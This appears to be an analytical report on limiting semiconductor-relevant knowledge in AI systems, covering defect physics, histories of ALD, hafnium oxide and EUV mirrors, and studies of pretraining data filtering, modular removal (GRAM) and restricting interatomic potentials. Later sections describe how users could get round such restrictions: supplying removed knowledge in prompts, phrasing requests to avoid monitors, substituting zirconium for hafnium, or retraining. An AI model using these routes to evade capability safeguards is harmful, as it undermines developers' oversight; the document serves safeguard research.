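| −Σ nᵢμᵢ | Cost of exchanging atoms with the surroundings; nᵢ is the number of atoms of element i added (negative if removed) and μᵢ is the energy of each in its source | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| qε | Energy of the electrons that the defect has given up | 0 | ε |
| Δ(q) | Correction for errors that arise because the simulated block is small and has a charge | 0 | 0.1 |
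| E(q) | Formation energy | 2.4 | 1.9 + ε |

The Fermi level, ε, is roughly the energy up to which electrons fill the available states, and doping raises or lowers it. An impurity with charge +1 has given an electron to the rest of the crystal, where it has energy ε, so this charge state takes more energy to form as the Fermi level rises.

The μ terms, called chemical potentials, depend on how the material is made. *U-Shaped Fermi-Level Dependence of Point-Defect Aggregation Enthalpy in Silicon* (2026) derives the value for hydrogen from the temperature and pressure of hydrogen gas, and the value for oxygen from the computed energies of quartz and silicon. Comparing papers requires checking the signs, because some, such as *ADAQ* (2020), count removed atoms as positive.

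The formation energy, E, predicts how many defects the material will contain. At equilibrium, this equals the number of available sites multiplied by exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Silicon has 5 × 10²² atoms per cubic centimetre, and kT is 0.11 electronvolts at 1,000 °C, so a formation energy of 2.4 electronvolts gives about 1.6 × 10¹³ neutral impurities per cubic centimetre. Rapid cooling can trap most of them in place.

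The formation energies of two charge states also give the transition level, the Fermi level at which both states cost the same:

ε(q/q′) = [E₀(q) − E₀(q′)] / (q′ − q)

E₀ is the formation energy when ε is zero. For the invented impurity, the transition level is (1.9 − 2.4) / (0 − 1), or 0.5 electronvolts. The impurity has charge +1 when the Fermi level is below this value and is neutral above it. Silicon's band gap is 1.1 electronvolts, so the transition level lies near the middle of the gap.

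#### Lost current in the solar cell

A level near the middle of the gap is bad for a solar cell. The impurity captures an electron and then a hole, and the pair disappears without adding to the current. William Shockley, William Read and Robert Hall developed the theory of this process in the 1950s. Kangsabanik and Thygesen (2025), in *Defect-Assisted Recombination in Semiconductors and Photovoltaic Device Parameters from First Principles*, write the Shockley-Read-Hall rate for a defect with one transition level in a form equivalent to this:

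R = N Cₙ Cₚ (np − n₀p₀) / [Cₙ(n + n₁) + Cₚ(p + p₁)]

- R is the number of electron-hole pairs lost per cubic centimetre per second.
- N is the number of defects per cubic centimetre.
- n and p are the densities of electrons and holes while the cell operates, and n₀ and p₀ are their densities in the dark.
- Cₙ and Cₚ are capture coefficients, which measure how readily the defect captures an electron or a hole.
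- n₁ and p₁ are the densities that electrons and holes would have if the Fermi level were at the transition level.

The formation energy affects N, and the transition level affects n₁ and p₁. If the cell has 10¹⁶ holes and 10¹⁴ electrons per cubic centimetre, and both capture coefficients are 10⁻⁹ cubic centimetres per second, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ lost pairs per cubic centimetre per second. Multiplying this by the electron's charge and the wafer's thickness gives the lost current. For a wafer 150 micrometres thick, that is almost 4 milliamperes per square centimetre, about a tenth of what a good silicon cell produces. If the transition level were at 0.1 electronvolts instead and nothing else changed, p₁ would be far larger and the loss would fall to about 0.1 milliamperes per square centimetre.

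The capture coefficients are the hardest part to calculate. Across the defects that Kangsabanik and Thygesen studied in seven solar materials, the coefficients range from below 10⁻¹⁸ to above 10⁻⁷ cubic centimetres per second. A transition level near the middle of the gap therefore suggests that a defect may be harmful but does not prove it.

#### Trapped charge in the transistor

Suppose that the same impurity collects where the silicon of a transistor meets the gate insulator, with 10¹² atoms per square centimetre and the same transition level. A rising gate voltage pushes the Fermi level at the surface past 0.5 electronvolts, and each impurity captures an electron and changes from +1 to neutral. This shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches on by an amount equal to the change in charge per unit area divided by the insulator's capacitance per unit area, κε₀/d. For an insulator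 equivalent to 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, the shift is about 0.05 volts, which is a serious error in a processor that runs on about 0.7 volts.

At the defect density calculated for the solar cell, only about one transistor channel in 30,000 would contain an impurity, if each channel measures 20 by 20 by 5 nanometres. Chip engineers therefore worry more about defects in the insulator and at its surface, and they calculate the transition levels of those defects in the same way. *Si/SiO2 MOSFET Reliability Physics* (2024) does this for missing oxygen atoms in a transistor's silicon dioxide. A defect whose transition level is too low never captures a hole from the channel, while one whose level is much too high stays positively charged. The defects that make a transistor drift with use have levels in between.

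Karl, Waldhoer and colleagues point out in *Efficient Quantum-Mechanical Modeling of Nonradiative Charge Transfer Processes* (2026) that most device simulators also use the Shockley-Read-Hall model for transistors. The model assumes that the atoms around a defect barely move when its charge changes, which Karl and colleagues say is wrong for virtually all defects that matter in technology. They recommend multiphonon theory, which accounts for this movement and can take its inputs from DFT. Kangsabanik and Thygesen use a version of the same theory to calculate capture coefficients for solar cells. An advance in this theory would help both the chip and solar industries, so a boundary between compute-relevant results and general materials science could not limit the benefit to one of them.

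The material sometimes suggests the likely use. A defect calculation for Cu₂ZnSnS₄ is almost certainly about solar cells, and one for a thin layer of silicon dioxide on silicon is probably about transistors. For silicon, you can't tell from the numbers alone which device the user has in mind.

General-purpose AI models cannot yet do these calculations reliably. Wang and colleagues tested four leading interatomic potentials on a missing antimony atom in Sb₂Se₃, a solar material, in five charge states. None consistently found the right arrangement of atoms. Ordinary potentials receive no information about charge, so they treat neutral and charged defects identically. Wang and colleagues then trained a potential on defect data with the total charge as an extra input, and tested it on missing selenium atoms in the same material. Its transition levels were within 0.02 electronvolts of the DFT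 values.

Methods that need less computation are useful mainly for a first selection. *Prescreening Point Defects in Semiconductors With Machine Learning* (2026) presents fast models for defects in silicon carbide, intended for work on quantum technology. The average error in formation energy is 1.1 electronvolts for extra atoms located between the regular sites. An error of that size would change the predicted number of defects at 1,000 °C by a factor of more than 20,000.

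### Three chip technologies that began elsewhere

A reviewer deciding whether a result is compute-relevant is also predicting what chipmakers will want later. The histories of ALD, hafnium oxide and EUV mirrors show how hard that prediction can be.

#### Atomic layer deposition

Atomic layer deposition (ALD) came from work on display panels. In 1974 Tuomo Suntola, a Finnish engineer who had recently developed a successful humidity sensor, joined a medical instrument company that wanted new products, and he decided that hospitals needed flat displays. According to Puurunen, he was looking at a periodic table that June when he thought of supplying the elements of a compound to a surface one at a time. Within a few months he grew the first films of zinc sulfide, the displays' light-emitting material, and in November he applied for a patent. By 1983 the displays were showing flight information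 at Helsinki airport.

Microchemistry, which Suntola set up in 1987, began with solar cells and catalysts, the only uses its licence for the ALD patents then covered. Soon after a change of ownership in 1990, the licence expanded to every use except displays. Suntola presented ALD to semiconductor researchers at a conference in Boston in 1994, and the Dutch chip-equipment company ASM bought Microchemistry in 1999. George (2013), in *Atomic Layer Deposition*, lists gate insulators, memory capacitors and displays as commercial successes of ALD.

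A reviewer in 1974 could have learned about ALD's use in chips by asking its inventor, Suntola. Puurunen reports that he saw great potential in semiconductor manufacturing from the beginning. Most other experts would have disagreed. Nobody is known to have infringed the patent during its lifetime, and Suntola thinks this was mainly because people considered the method too slow and complex to be useful. In the Millennium Technology Prize's *How the 2018 MTP innovation evolved from science fiction to reality*, he recalls a professor telling him that ALD was impossible when a Finnish factory was already using it.

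By about 1980, the insulating layers in Suntola's displays were known to withstand more than 4 million volts per centimetre, far more than anyone had reported for conventional thin films. A reviewer who considered the layers' properties rather than their stated purpose would have had good reason to think of chips.

#### Hafnium oxide

Optics companies used hafnium oxide in mirror and lens coatings long before chipmakers adopted it. It has a high refractive index and lets ultraviolet light through. Chipmakers had little interest in it because silicon dioxide was an excellent gate insulator and was easy to grow on silicon. In the 1990s, silicon dioxide films were approaching the thickness at which they leak current, so researchers searched known oxides for a replacement that would not react with silicon. Intel began selling processors with hafnium-based gate insulators in 2007.

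In 1980, someone reviewing a paper on optical coatings would have had no reason to mention transistors. A crude property test would have flagged hafnium oxide, because its dielectric constant and band gap both fall within the example ranges given earlier. But the test would also have flagged the oxides of zirconium and lanthanum, and those two properties could not have shown which oxide would succeed.

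Chipmakers were already using hafnium oxide when researchers reported in 2011 that thin films of it containing small amounts of other elements can be ferroelectric, which means that they stay polarised after the voltage is removed. This unexpected property makes the films candidates for a new kind of memory. A reviewer's decision about a material can therefore become outdated even if the reviewer understood all its known uses.

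#### Mirrors for extreme-ultraviolet light

Ordinary lenses absorb EUV light, so EUV machines use mirrors with many alternating layers, each a few nanometres thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the reflections reinforce each other. In *Multilayer optics past and future* (2016), Spiller dates his early work on such mirrors to 1972. According to Kinoshita's *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2005), the first versions were for X-ray microscopes and reflected too little light to be practical. In 1985 Troy Barbee and colleagues reported mirrors that came close to the theoretical limit at a wavelength of about 20 nanometres.

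Hiroo Kinoshita, who worked on chip lithography at the Japanese telephone company NTT, got the idea of EUV lithography from a paper on multilayer mirrors by Barbee and James Underwood (Hecht, 2023, *Hiroo Kinoshita*). He soon used such mirrors to print a simple pattern. When he presented the result to Japanese physicists in 1986, many did not believe he had made an image with X-rays and treated it as "a big fish story". Turning the idea into a production machine took more than 30 years and billions of dollars.

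A reviewer could hardly have predicted this use in 1972. By 1985, a lithography specialist who happened to read the right paper could have seen it, but a panel of physicists would probably have rejected the idea. A property test could also have failed, because Barbee's result was outside the wavelength range of 1 to 15 nanometres in the earlier example. The industry later settled on 13.5 nanometres because mirrors of molybdenum and silicon reflect best at that wavelength.

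The supporting work came from fields even further from chipmaking. Kinoshita recalls that colleagues who studied superconducting films made the multilayer coating that encouraged him to start the project. The company that later polished his mirrors had improved its methods while making corrective optics for the Hubble Space Telescope. A boundary drawn in the 1980s would have had to cover superconductors and astronomy to stop every contribution to EUV lithography.

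#### What a reviewer could look for

Missing information about the result only partly explains why reviewers failed in these cases. Chipmakers did not yet have the problem that hafnium oxide, in particular, would solve. A reviewer might do better by asking whether a result sets a record for some property that chips depend on, such as an insulator's breakdown strength or a mirror's reflectivity. A reviewer who asked this would have picked out Suntola's insulating films around 1980 and Barbee's mirrors in 1985, but not hafnium oxide. The reviewer would also have raised many false alarms, since most records in materials science never lead to a product.

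The long delays leave some time to correct a boundary. Decades passed between the first multilayer mirrors and the first chips made with them, so a reviewer could have reconsidered the mirrors several times as chipmakers' needs changed. This helps only if the developer still controls the later answers, because a new decision cannot withdraw a result already published in a journal. The delay may also shorten as AI takes over more of the search.

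Overblocking would also have done harm, because a rule against better EUV mirrors would have held back astronomy and plasma research as well as chipmaking. Research on EUV lithography improved the mirrors that astronomers use. *LLNL multilayer mirrors fly on NASA solar mission* (2010) describes a NASA spacecraft that photographs the Sun every 10 seconds using mirrors that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory originally developed for chipmaking. CXRO's *Optical Coatings* describes a facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that coats mirrors for lithography machines, space telescopes and instruments that study plasmas.

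## Leaving chip knowledge out of a language model

The training data is the earliest place to set a boundary. A language model trained on no texts about chipmaking should be worse at helping with it, and users cannot extract knowledge that the model never acquired. However, many of those texts also teach the model about solar cells, sensors and other fields it is meant to keep.

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The developer splits a large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next one. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens, so better predictions lower the loss. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. To keep a subject out,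 a developer can change the text the model reads, the tokens it learns from, or the parameters the program adjusts.

### Three ways to remove a subject

A paper on solar cells might contain these two sentences, invented for illustration: "An alumina film grown at 200 °C leaves few charge traps on silicon. The same film can insulate the gate of a transistor." A developer who wants a model to know about solar cells but not chips would want to remove only the second sentence.

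Document filtering can't do that, because it keeps or deletes whole documents:

1. A strong language model labels a sample of documents, following a written definition of the unwanted subject.
2. The developer uses these labels to train a classifier, a much smaller program that can score every document in the collection cheaply.
3. The developer deletes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.
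4. The new model trains on what remains.

Token filtering applies the same idea to single words and passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests two versions, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model reads the sentence about the transistor, but the training program ignores its predictions there, so the model doesn't learn to produce such text. Removal also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the sentence. Both versions leave the sentence about charge traps intact.

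The classifier has to judge each token in context, since "gate" may mean part of a transistor or the entrance to a garden. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train a small classifier. Labelling individual tokens can be useful because models learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents.

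The third method lets the model learn the subject, but confines most of the knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their version gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM:

1. Before training, the developer chooses the subjects to isolate. For each one, the developer adds a module, a small group of extra neurons, to every layer of the network.
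2. On general text, the program adjusts the general parameters. Occasionally it also switches on a random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
3. On text about an isolated subject, the general parameters and that subject's module make the predictions together. The program always adjusts the module, but adjusts the general parameters only some of the time.
4. After training, the developer deletes the module to remove the subject, or keeps it for trusted users.

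Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets. Under such a scheme, the solar-cell paper would probably count as general text, so its sentence about transistors would help train the general parameters.

All three methods resist later retraining better than attempts to erase a subject from a finished model, but anyone with the model's parameters and enough text on the subject can still teach the subject to the model.

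Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier detects text about a subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at it. The difference matters a great deal for chips. In the invented example, a chip engineer would learn more from the sentence about charge traps, but even a perfect token filter would keep that sentence.

### Removing medicine from small models

Rathi and Radford could only train models too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the field to keep. They trained the models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages.

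Rathi and Radford measured how much medicine a model had lost by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need about one 7,000th of that model's training computation. To match the largest model trained with document filtering, it would need about one 30th. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

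These ratios can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so computation grows with the square of the size. By this rough conversion, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 20 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In free-form answers they often used medical words wrongly. For example, one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

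When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, since large models can still learn the retained subjects from what is left. However, more aggressive filtering made predictions worse on every subject. In a series of models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering worsened predictions of biology text less than document filtering did.

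### What the removal cost biology

Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable drop in scores on their multiple-choice tests of biology and other retained subjects. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used a more sensitive measure and found a clear decline in performance. They trained models with both kinds of filtering and recorded the task loss, the loss on the correct answer to an exam question when the model sees no answer options. The table gives the increase in task loss for their largest models, which have about a billion parameters, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

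| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

If the logarithms are natural, as is standard, an increase of 0.44 means the model gives each token of the correct answer about two-thirds of its former probability, on average. An increase of 1.01 cuts the probability to about a third, and 3.04 cuts it to about a twentieth.

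In the first two rows, the loss in biology was about a third of the loss in medicine. Across the four model sizes that Glarou and Jaggi trained, this proportion varied between 24% and 35% with no clear trend, and it was nearly the same for both kinds of filter. By this measure, token filtering removed more medicine but also more biology.

The document filter was deliberately broad, deleting the top fifth of the text by medical score. In a test sample, it caught 99% of the medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it deleted were medical. A threshold that balanced the two kinds of error would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the broad filter raised the loss on biology papers about 1.3 times as much as it raised the loss on medical papers.

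The last row shows Glarou and Jaggi's own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of the deleted documents. This removed more medical knowledge than token filtering and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. However, labelling errors do more harm with this method, because the program trains the model against any document mislabelled as medical. If the unwanted subject were chips, training against a mislabelled solar-cell paper would make the model worse at solar cells.

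Several differences probably explain why Rathi and Radford saw no drop in biology, although neither team tested them separately. A multiple-choice score changes only when the model ranks a different option first, so a model can become less sure of the right answer without losing points. Glarou and Jaggi note that the accuracy of small models can also stay near chance, which leaves little room for a fall. Their biology test has 454 questions, so luck alone can easily move a score by two percentage points. Rathi and Radford also chose a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error, so their filter probably deleted less biology. Even so, the caption to one of their charts mentions a slight drop in biology. Evaluations of how much a boundary harms a retained field should therefore report losses as well as exam scores.

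### GRAM's nuclear-physics module

GRAM is the closest test of separating chip knowledge from the rest of physics, because one of its modules isolates nuclear physics. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on nuclear physics, virology, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data.

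Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio, the fraction of a full training run that an ordinary model needs to predict the same text as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 1 means no loss. The ratio stayed close to 1 on general text. On the removed subjects, it fell less than one might expect, to an average of 0.69 in a model with 200 million parameters.

This effect is much smaller than the 7,000-fold slowdown, but the two are hard to compare because each isolated subject made up only 0.25% of GRAM's training text, so even the ordinary model had little chance to learn much about it. As the models grew to 5 billion parameters, removal became more effective relative to an ordinary model of the same size, although the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

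For a chip boundary, it would be most useful to know how much deleting nuclear physics affects the rest of physics. Roland and colleagues report a single average for all general text, which would barely change even if the effect were large. General research papers make up about 1% of that text, and the rest is web pages and code. If the test text has the same mix, a loss increase of 0.44 on every one of those papers would raise the average by less than 0.005.

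One of their example sentences describes how the "PES" (potential energy surface) of an atomic nucleus slopes towards scission, the point at which the nucleus splits. Deleting the nuclear module raised the loss mainly on specialist terms, including "fission", "scission" and "PES". But chemists and materials scientists also use potential energy surfaces constantly, and an interatomic potential is a model of one. This suggests that a module for one branch of physics can absorb terms that other branches need, though a single sentence is weak evidence and an abbreviation is hard to predict anyway.

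In a smaller experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues measured the trade-off between isolating a topic and keeping the model good at everything else. They varied how often stories on an isolated topic adjusted the general parameters. When these stories never adjusted them, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on the removed topics. When they always did, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89. Letting the isolated stories adjust the general parameters improved the model on general stories, but those parameters also learned the topics that the developer wanted to remove.

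The first limitation Roland and colleagues list is that if an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, gives the same warning in its summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. It adds that none of its production models use GRAM, and that the experiments measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks.

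### From medicine to chips

None of these experiments removed chip knowledge, so any conclusion about chips is an inference. Chips and solar cells probably have more in common than medicine and biology do, at least in their theory. The same formation energies and formula for lost carriers describe a defect in either device. Medicine, by contrast, includes many facts that biologists seldom need, such as drug doses and the symptoms of rare diseases.

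Chipmaking also has facts of this kind, such as how to align the layers of a processor or correct an EUV mask. Solar researchers rarely need them, and a filter could remove them with fairly little loss of other useful knowledge. Removing the physics of transistors would cause a much larger loss. If a filter covered both, the model would probably lose more on solar cells than the third lost in biology, and less than that on batteries.

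The share of chip text in the training data also matters. Educational web pages like those in these experiments probably contain less text about chips than about medicine, so a filter could delete less overall. But a developer who trains a materials AI mainly on research papers would have much more to delete. Repeating Glarou and Jaggi's experiment with chips as the removed subject, and testing the model on exam questions from each retained field, would replace these guesses with measurements. Their largest model needed only five graphics processors, so a university could run this experiment.

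Labelling would be harder for chips than for medicine, because people disagree about which results are compute-relevant. GRAM still works well when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues hid half the labels, its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for ordinary filtering. They leave open what happens when labelling errors follow a pattern, and for chips the errors would probably cluster around silicon surfaces and thin insulating films.

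Filtering also makes it harder to allow exceptions within the removed subject. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could still recognise medical text, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. After further training, the models filtered by token removal declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. A developer could probably train a chip-filtered model to decline questions about chips in general, but training it to help with power electronics and not with processors would be harder.

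A boundary in the training data is also slow to correct if it leaves too much in. If chipmakers unexpectedly adopt a material, as they did with hafnium oxide, the developer cannot filter that material out of a finished model and would have to pretrain a new one. Removing too much is easier to correct. Rathi and Radford found that a developer could restore a removed subject fairly efficiently with more training.

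### Rederiving what was removed

A capable model might work out the missing knowledge for itself. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of a post by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could do this or keep learning after release. One reply was that removal would still help, because a model that has to rederive virology uses far more computation than one that already knows it, and because the developer of a closed model can monitor the material that users supply. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest that very large models might learn a subject from a few examples that slipped through the filter, or from a search tool. They also expect such a model to reason at length about the subject, which would give a monitoring program more to check.

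How much chip knowledge a model could rederive probably depends on the kind of knowledge. Suppose a model is trained on nothing about gate insulators but can reason about capacitors and how electrons leak through thin barriers. A user asks for a film that holds as much charge as possible at a low voltage without leaking. The model infers from the capacitance formula that the film needs a high dielectric constant, and from the physics of leakage that it needs a wide band gap. These two properties are the basic specification of a gate insulator, and the model needs no information about transistors to derive them.

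A model trained without knowledge of process integration would have great difficulty reconstructing it from physics. No general formula predicts which residue from a cleaning step will ruin the yield several steps later, so engineers find out by measuring wafers. Removing manufacturing know-how should therefore work better than removing the physics behind new materials. Unfortunately, today's materials AIs help most with the physics.

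The removal experiments provide little evidence about this objection, because the models were too small for long scientific reasoning. Evidence from much stronger models is mixed. GPT-6 Astra solved most of its physics problems without web access, but it had already learned much physics in training. AI agents did much worse at open-ended research, so a model working alone might often fail to rediscover a removed subject. But a chip engineer could guide it and give it a DFT program or an interatomic potential, whose physics does not come from the filtered text.

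The engineer could also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which document filtering failed once the model could read the removed information there. The engineer may not even need to do this, because they can ask for a stable oxide with a dielectric constant above 20 and a band gap above 5 electronvolts without mentioning chips. Monitoring would then help less than it does in virology, where long reasoning about a dangerous virus is conspicuous. Reasoning about this oxide looks much the same whether the user is designing a processor or a capacitor for an electric car.

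## Restricting models that predict how atoms behave

Filters that detect words about chips don't work on an interatomic potential, because it handles no text. It takes in atomic positions and returns energies and forces, none of which reveal the user's purpose. A block of hafnium oxide has the same description whether it comes from a lens coating or a gate insulator, so the potential returns the same numbers in either case.

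A developer could still exclude certain elements or whole datasets from training, or refuse to run the potential on certain structures. Excluding data works only if the potential cannot predict how the missing materials behave from data on the others, and recent potentials are good at such predictions.

### UMA, one potential for many fields

*UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of potentials that Meta released in 2025 and updated in March 2026. Meta trained them on 459 million structures from five datasets covering inorganic crystals, molecules, catalysts, molecular crystals and metal-organic frameworks (porous solids that can capture gases). Wood and colleagues list drug discovery, energy storage and semiconductor manufacturing as applications, and users can apply the same model to each without retraining it.

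The datasets come from DFT calculations with different settings, so two of them can give different energies for the same structure. The user therefore also chooses which dataset's settings UMA should imitate. Wood and colleagues call this choice the "task", but it is weak evidence of the user's purpose, because a chip engineer can select the catalyst settings as easily as a catalyst researcher can.

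Most of the parameters in the small and medium models belong to "experts", which are alternative sets of weights for the same layer. UMA combines them in a weighted average:

W = Σ αₖWₖ

Wₖ is the weight matrix of expert k, and αₖ is that expert's share of the average. The shares depend on the elements present, the electric charge, the electron spin and the task. They do not depend on where the atoms are, so UMA can compute the average once, before a simulation starts. The medium model has 1.4 billion parameters before averaging and about 50 million after.

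A developer could try deleting the experts that handle chip materials, much as GRAM deletes a module. Wood and colleagues found that many experts used for catalysts are also used for inorganic crystals, while those used for molecules are mostly different. Deleting experts might therefore separate molecules from the other fields, but it would probably make the model worse at both catalysts and crystals.

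### UMA compared with specialised models

The table compares the medium UMA model with the most accurate specialised model in each test. Adsorption energy is the change in energy when a molecule attaches to a surface.

| Average error | UMA | Best specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adsorption energy, familiar catalysts (meV) | 31.8 | 149.1 |
| Adsorption energy, unfamiliar catalysts and molecules (meV) | 45.5 | 306.5 |
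| Forces, familiar catalysts (meV per ångström) | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| Energy, inorganic crystals (meV per atom) | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| Forces, inorganic crystals (meV per ångström) | 50.7 | 46.3 |

UMA's large advantage on adsorption energies is weak evidence that training on many fields helps, because UMA and the specialist model differ in other ways. The specialist predicts the adsorption energy directly, while UMA predicts the total energy with and without the molecule and subtracts, which may account better for how the surface rearranges itself. UMA's training data also included 14 million clean surfaces that earlier models had not used. The specialist still predicts the forces on catalysts more accurately.

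The comparison on crystals has the opposite problem. The specialist with the lowest errors does not derive its forces from its energies, so a simulation can gain or lose energy for no physical reason. A fine-tuned version scored 1.94 on a measure of error in heat conduction, against about 0.2 for UMA, so it would be a poor tool for designing a heat spreader. Another specialist, eSEN, does derive forces from energies, and its error on crystals was 16.2 meV per atom. UMA's error was only slightly higher, and both are within the range of 10 to 20 meV per atom that Wood and colleagues consider useful in practice.

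Comparisons between models of the same design are more informative. A small model without experts did worse when trained on all five datasets than when trained on one. With experts, it roughly matched the versions trained on one dataset. The largest model usually did better with all five. The improvement was clearest for molecular crystals. The small UMA model's average error in lattice energy, the energy that holds such a crystal together, was 2.7 kilojoules per mole, compared with 6.2 for a version trained only on molecular crystals.

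A developer could therefore offer a small catalyst model in place of a universal one without losing much accuracy on catalysts. Whether that would prevent the model's use in chip research depends on how much of what it learns about catalysts also applies to chip materials.

### How SevenNet-Omni transfers accuracy between fields

*Optimizing cross-domain transfer for universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (Kim, You and colleagues, 2026) presents SevenNet-Omni, a potential trained on 242 million structures from 15 datasets to transfer better across domains. Most of the researchers work at Seoul National University, and some work at Samsung Electronics, which makes chips. One motivating example is atomic layer deposition (ALD) in chip manufacturing, where the potential has to describe both the gas molecules and the solid surface.

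Combining the datasets is difficult because researchers usually compute crystals and molecules with different functionals. A functional is the approximation that a DFT calculation uses for the interactions between electrons. Kim and colleagues divide the model's parameters into shared ones, which learn from every dataset, and task-specific ones, which learn from datasets with one group of settings. The predicted energy of a structure x at settings T is then a sum:

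E(x, T) = S(x) + C(x, T)

S is the energy that the shared parameters give by themselves, and C is the correction for the chosen settings. Many combinations of S and C fit the training data equally well. If C captures most of the chemistry, the model can be accurate on crystals at the crystal settings and still fail on molecules at those settings, because the training data has no examples of molecules at the crystal settings. Kim and colleagues add a penalty for large task-specific parameters so that S captures as much of the chemistry as possible. They also recompute about 0.1% of the structures from six large datasets, about 125,000 in all, at the crystal settings to form a bridging set.

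They tested both ideas on MPtrj, a dataset of inorganic crystals, and SPICE, a dataset of organic molecules computed with a more expensive functional. The model had to predict forces in molecules at the crystal settings:

1. A model trained on MPtrj alone made large errors.
2. Training on both datasets reduced the errors. A penalty on the task-specific parameters reduced them further, and worked better than a penalty on every parameter.
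3. Training on MPtrj and a bridging set of 0.1% of SPICE, without the rest of SPICE, was still not accurate enough.
4. Training on MPtrj, all of SPICE and the bridging set brought a large improvement. Adding the penalty gave the best result of all.

The bridging set seems to teach the model to convert between settings, while most of the chemistry comes from the full dataset. This is mildly encouraging for a boundary, because a user could not repair a crystal-only model with a tiny sample of molecules. However, SPICE is public, so the user could add all of it. Withholding the bridging set also would not be enough to prevent transfer, since joint training had already helped without one.

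Deleting the task-specific parameters for a blocked field would not help much either, because the penalty moves knowledge out of those parameters and into the shared ones. GRAM's training instead concentrates knowledge of a subject in the part that the developer can remove.

### Leaving out elements

An element is easy to define and to remove from a dataset. The four below are all important in electronics, but their other uses differ greatly.

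| Element left out | Chip uses affected | Other science lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon | Transistor channels, oxide and nitride insulators | Most solar cells, some battery electrodes, glass, many minerals |
| Gallium | Transistors, mostly for power and radio | LEDs, lasers, solar cells for satellites |
| Hafnium | Gate insulators, ferroelectric memory | Optical coatings, heat-resistant alloys, nuclear control rods |
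| Copper | Wiring | Carbon dioxide catalysts, battery foil, many superconductors |

Leaving out hafnium is the only reasonable tradeoff. Leaving out gallium would remove most LED research and barely affect processors, and leaving out silicon or copper would damage several fields the restriction is meant to preserve. Even with hafnium left out, an engineer could run the calculation with zirconium and adjust the result, because zirconium is chemically very similar and its oxide is also a good insulator.

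A potential may also be able to make accurate predictions for an element missing from its training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests of models on groups of materials left out of their training. The models predicted the energy needed to form a compound from its elements. Li and colleagues scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. When they left out one element at a time from a large public database, a neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. It scored between 0.95 and 0.97 when they left out all of the fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table. The fourth row includes copper and gallium, and the sixth includes hafnium.

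Even a small dataset can be enough for a model to make predictions about an element left out of its training. Li and colleagues took about 1,200 structures made from the six elements chromium through copper, left out those containing copper, and trained a simple model based on decision trees on the rest. It scored 0.87 on the copper compounds, compared with 0.93 in an ordinary test with no element left out.

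The clearest failures were for compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Leaving out oxygen would block predictions for silicon dioxide and hafnium oxide, but also for most minerals, many catalysts and most battery cathodes. It might not block them completely. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.9 with DFT. Li and colleagues note that a simple linear correction can fix such a bias, so a user with a few DFT results could recover much of the accuracy.

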